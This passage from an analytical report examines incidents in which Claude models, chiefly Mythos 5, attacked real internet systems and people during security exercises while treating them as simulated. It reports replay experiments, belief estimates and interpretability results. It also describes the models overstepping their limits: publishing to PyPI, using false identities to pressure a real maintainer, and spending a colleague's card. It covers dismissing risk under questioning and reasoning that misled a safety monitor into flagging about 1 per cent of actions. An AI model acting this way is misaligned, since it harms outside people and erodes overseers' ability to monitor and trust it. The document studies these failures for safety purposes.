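Anthropic suggested in July that more advanced models might respond better, because only the most recent of the three had stopped. Its later experiments weaken that suggestion. The researchers took a transcript up to a chosen point, sometimes changed what the model had just read or thought, and had the model continue from there many times.

| Model | What the researchers changed | Share of replays in which it went on |
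|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| | Added a record of a years-old business | 67% |
| | Added a notice that forbade access | 23% |
| | Added a message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | About 45% |
| | Made the internet look more clearly real | About 45% |
| | Added a line stating that the host was on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Internal research model | Nothing | 94.5% |
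| | Started its reasoning with a statement that the target was real | 0% |
| | Started its reasoning with a statement that the internet was simulated | 100% |

The rows for different models aren't directly comparable, because each model had its own exercise and the researchers counted different actions over different stretches of the transcripts. Comparisons within a model are still informative.

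The internal research model seems to have been lucky to stop. In replays, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time, even though it could see the real company's name. Anthropic notes that it might still have stopped eventually if each decision was fairly independent of the last. Its actions closely followed its stated belief, so the main problem was that it rarely came to believe the target was real.

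Opus 4.7 is the best example of the third diagnosis. It exclaimed that the website was real, and it called the people in the company's records real users. In two of the four runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Asked during the attack whether the company was real, it answered yes 89 per cent of the time, and it said 75 per cent of the time that it had permission. When the researchers asked what the system was, it gave these probabilities on average:

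- 47 per cent for a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers
- 27 per cent for something built for the exercise
- 25 per cent for an unrelated real company

The model continued even though it estimated a one in four chance that the company had nothing to do with the exercise. Further evidence that the company was real did not change the model's behavior, but evidence that the model lacked permission did, so its false belief was about permission.

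The permission may instead have been only an excuse. When Anthropic asked who had granted it and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not. These concessions may mean that the belief was shallow, or that the model backs down under pointed questioning.

The early version of Opus 4.6 is harder to classify. It never described its surroundings as simulated in its reasoning, but it treated the machines as part of the exercise in 87 per cent of the passages. A practice machine is a real machine, just as a spreadsheet in a practice office is arguably a real spreadsheet, so the model was wrong about whose machine it was attacking. This is a variant of the second diagnosis. The model may also not have thought about ownership enough to hold any belief about it, since it raised the possibility of an unrelated owner in only 1 per cent of the passages.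 Anthropic has assessed this case only briefly.

### Whether Mythos 5 believed it

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, and wrote that Mythos 5 believed PyPI was part of the simulation. By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also attributed the incidents to motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. In September, Anthropic withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed, because it had based them on the models' own statements.

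Some of Mythos 5's confidence was reasonable. According to its prompt, it was in a simulation, and designers of security exercises often include realistic details. Suppose the prompt made a simulation a thousand times as probable as the real internet, and each sign of reality was twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. Ten independent signs would then bring the odds to about even, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. But the signs aren't independent, because a good imitation would reproduce many of them together, so the model could justifiably have still believed it was in a simulation after seeing ten.

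But the model became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. The researchers interrupted the transcript at many points and asked the model about this. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it said they might in up to about 88 per cent of its answers. This fell to about 15 per cent by action 250 and to near zero when the package went online, at around action 1,400. Evidence that the systems were real accumulated throughout, so the model should not have become more confident that it was in a simulation.

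Mythos 5 could also recognise real evidence more often than it said so in writing. When copies of the model saw each result on its own, they judged 79 per cent of the results to come from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1 per cent of its actions. The comparison is a little unfair, since the copies hadn't read the preceding context and were asked directly, but the difference is very large.

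At action 81, the researchers asked for the probability that the target was real, and the model answered 5 per cent. When they asked why it was going ahead, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent at most. A 5 per cent chance that the target was real was a reason to stop, and the model's decision to continue was no reason to lower the estimate. In cases where the model had acknowledged some risk and was challenged in this way, it responded 56 per cent of the time by claiming there was no risk and 7 per cent of the time by stopping or limiting its actions.

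The replays seem to support the third diagnosis. When the model was about to commit to its plan, it wrote that the internet might be real in about 11 per cent of replays. Stronger signs of reality raised that share to about 88 per cent, but the model's actions didn't change. In one replay it wrote that this looked like the real index or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

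Yet a single line stating that the host was on the public internet stopped the model from using that route, although in 22 per cent of replays it then searched for a simulated place to publish the package. If it had known the library was real and hadn't cared, the line should have made no difference. But someone who suspects the truth and avoids checking might also stop once it is undeniable, so the result doesn't prove that the model's earlier belief was sincere.

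Anthropic also examined the model's internal states with a tool that turns activations into written descriptions. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model referred to its surroundings as simulated, the description contained a sign that the surroundings were real, though nothing in the nearby text did. A second tool showed slightly more activity linked to words such as "perhaps" when the model called the environment simulated than in comparable passages. Both results suggest a doubt that the model didn't express, but Anthropic treats neither as decisive, because the first tool's descriptions can include made-up details and the second tool gives only scores for single words.

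The model's written reasoning is also weak evidence. In another set of security tests, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning and didn't reliably admit it when asked. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 reports internal signs that the model knows its reckless actions are transgressive as it takes them. This slightly favours the third diagnosis, but a model can know that an action breaks the rules of an exercise without knowing that it harms an outsider.

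The second diagnosis still seems to fit best, if "believed" is taken in a fairly weak sense. Mythos 5 treated the internet as simulated despite evidence against this, and the assumption was convenient, but it may never have been sure. A model that assigns a small probability to its environment being real and acts anyway falls between the second and third diagnoses, and there is no settled test for whether a model believes something. Anthropic reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

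### Real websites and supposed characters

AISI's *Incident Report*, published by the UK institute in August, covers 122 runs of seven models between 25 and 28 July. The institute had given the models internet access deliberately, not through a misconfigured connection. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure one of the project's maintainers, who refused.

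The agent again considered whether its surroundings were real, but this time it concluded from the date that they probably were. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes its reasoning: "It seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real". (GitHub is the website that hosted the project.) According to iTnews, the agent still seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise.

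If that is right, the agent recognised the website as real but had a false belief about the people who used it. Its concept of a person may well cover real people, since it had learned the word from human writing, but it didn't see these two developers as outsiders whom its actions could harm. It may instead have known they were real and deceived them anyway. According to the institute's technical report, which Willison quotes on his blog, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. The phrase "part of the exercise" is also ambiguous, because it could describe real people who had volunteered to take part.

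The same division appeared when Anthropic recreated the exercises in simulation. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of 150 runs. In about three quarters of those harmful runs, it seemed to treat everything as simulated. In the rest, it accepted that the computers and networks were real but explained the people it met as bots or actors. It did not write in any of the harmful runs that both the systems and the people were real.

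This fits a model that has some objection to harming real people and gets around it by classifying them as not real. But it doesn't show whether the classification led to the harm or was an excuse for it. The comparison of blackmail rates had the same problem. Also, everything in these recreated exercises was simulated, so the model's classification was correct.

### Habits from practice

Mythos 5 had encountered many imitation websites before. Anthropic suggests that its models may tend to conclude they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain, because many of their training environments are simulations. A model that always guessed "simulated" would be right throughout such training and wrong only when it reached something real. The CoinRun agent was likewise right to run to the end of the level during training.

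That guess does no harm unless the model also thinks that being in a simulation permits actions it would otherwise avoid. Anthropic found examples of this in Mythos 5's training. In one, the model had to buy a ticket and had access only to a colleague's credit card. It noted that using the card without clear authorisation might be misuse, then used it on the grounds that it was in a sandbox. Reckless or dishonest actions with this kind of justification occurred in about 0.025 per cent of its training episodes. Many arose in faulty tasks where the intended solution was unavailable, much like the exercises in the incidents.

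The evidence that training caused the incidents is limited. The rate of this behaviour in the computer and website tasks where it was concentrated fell from about 0.65 per cent early in Mythos 5's training to 0.14 per cent late in it, so the rewards don't seem to have encouraged it overall. Anthropic found no single root cause, but a version of the model with more varied alignment training reasoned in a less biased way, averaging about 2.8 compared with the released version's 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. Some of that training consists of impossible tasks that reward the model only for accepting failure.

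If this explanation is right, the model carried an expectation about where it is and a rule about what is acceptable there from simulation into reality. Neither requires any change in what "person", "company" or "PyPI" refers to.

### What the models are told

Anthropic thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had stated clearly which systems were in scope. The replays only partly support this. A reminder that all other systems were out of bounds stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last thing the model read, but in only 40 per cent when the model had taken three turns after reading it. The runs in the incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours, so one sentence at the start might not be enough.

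Permission to give up worked better in one case. The researchers told the internal research model that it could end the task without penalty if a fault made the task impossible. It then gave up in every replay that started when its target had disappeared, and in 40 per cent of replays that started when it was debating whether the internet was real.

Anthropic has since added a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests, and has set requirements for partners who run unreleased models without the usual filters. It has monitors that stop a test or training run if a model unexpectedly reaches the internet. AISI now requires a reason for giving agents internet access, and checks that each task is correctly specified and that the intended solution works. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to think no permitted solution existed, but the agent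 also misbehaved in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

Most of what is known about the four Claude cases comes from Anthropic, which trained the models, and other models graded many of the transcripts. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently. Using models as graders is risky here because the agent's written reasoning can mislead them. One of Anthropic's existing monitors, itself a Claude model, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions during the incident because that reasoning led it to treat the internet as simulated. When the researchers showed the monitor only the instructions, the actions and their results, it flagged about half.
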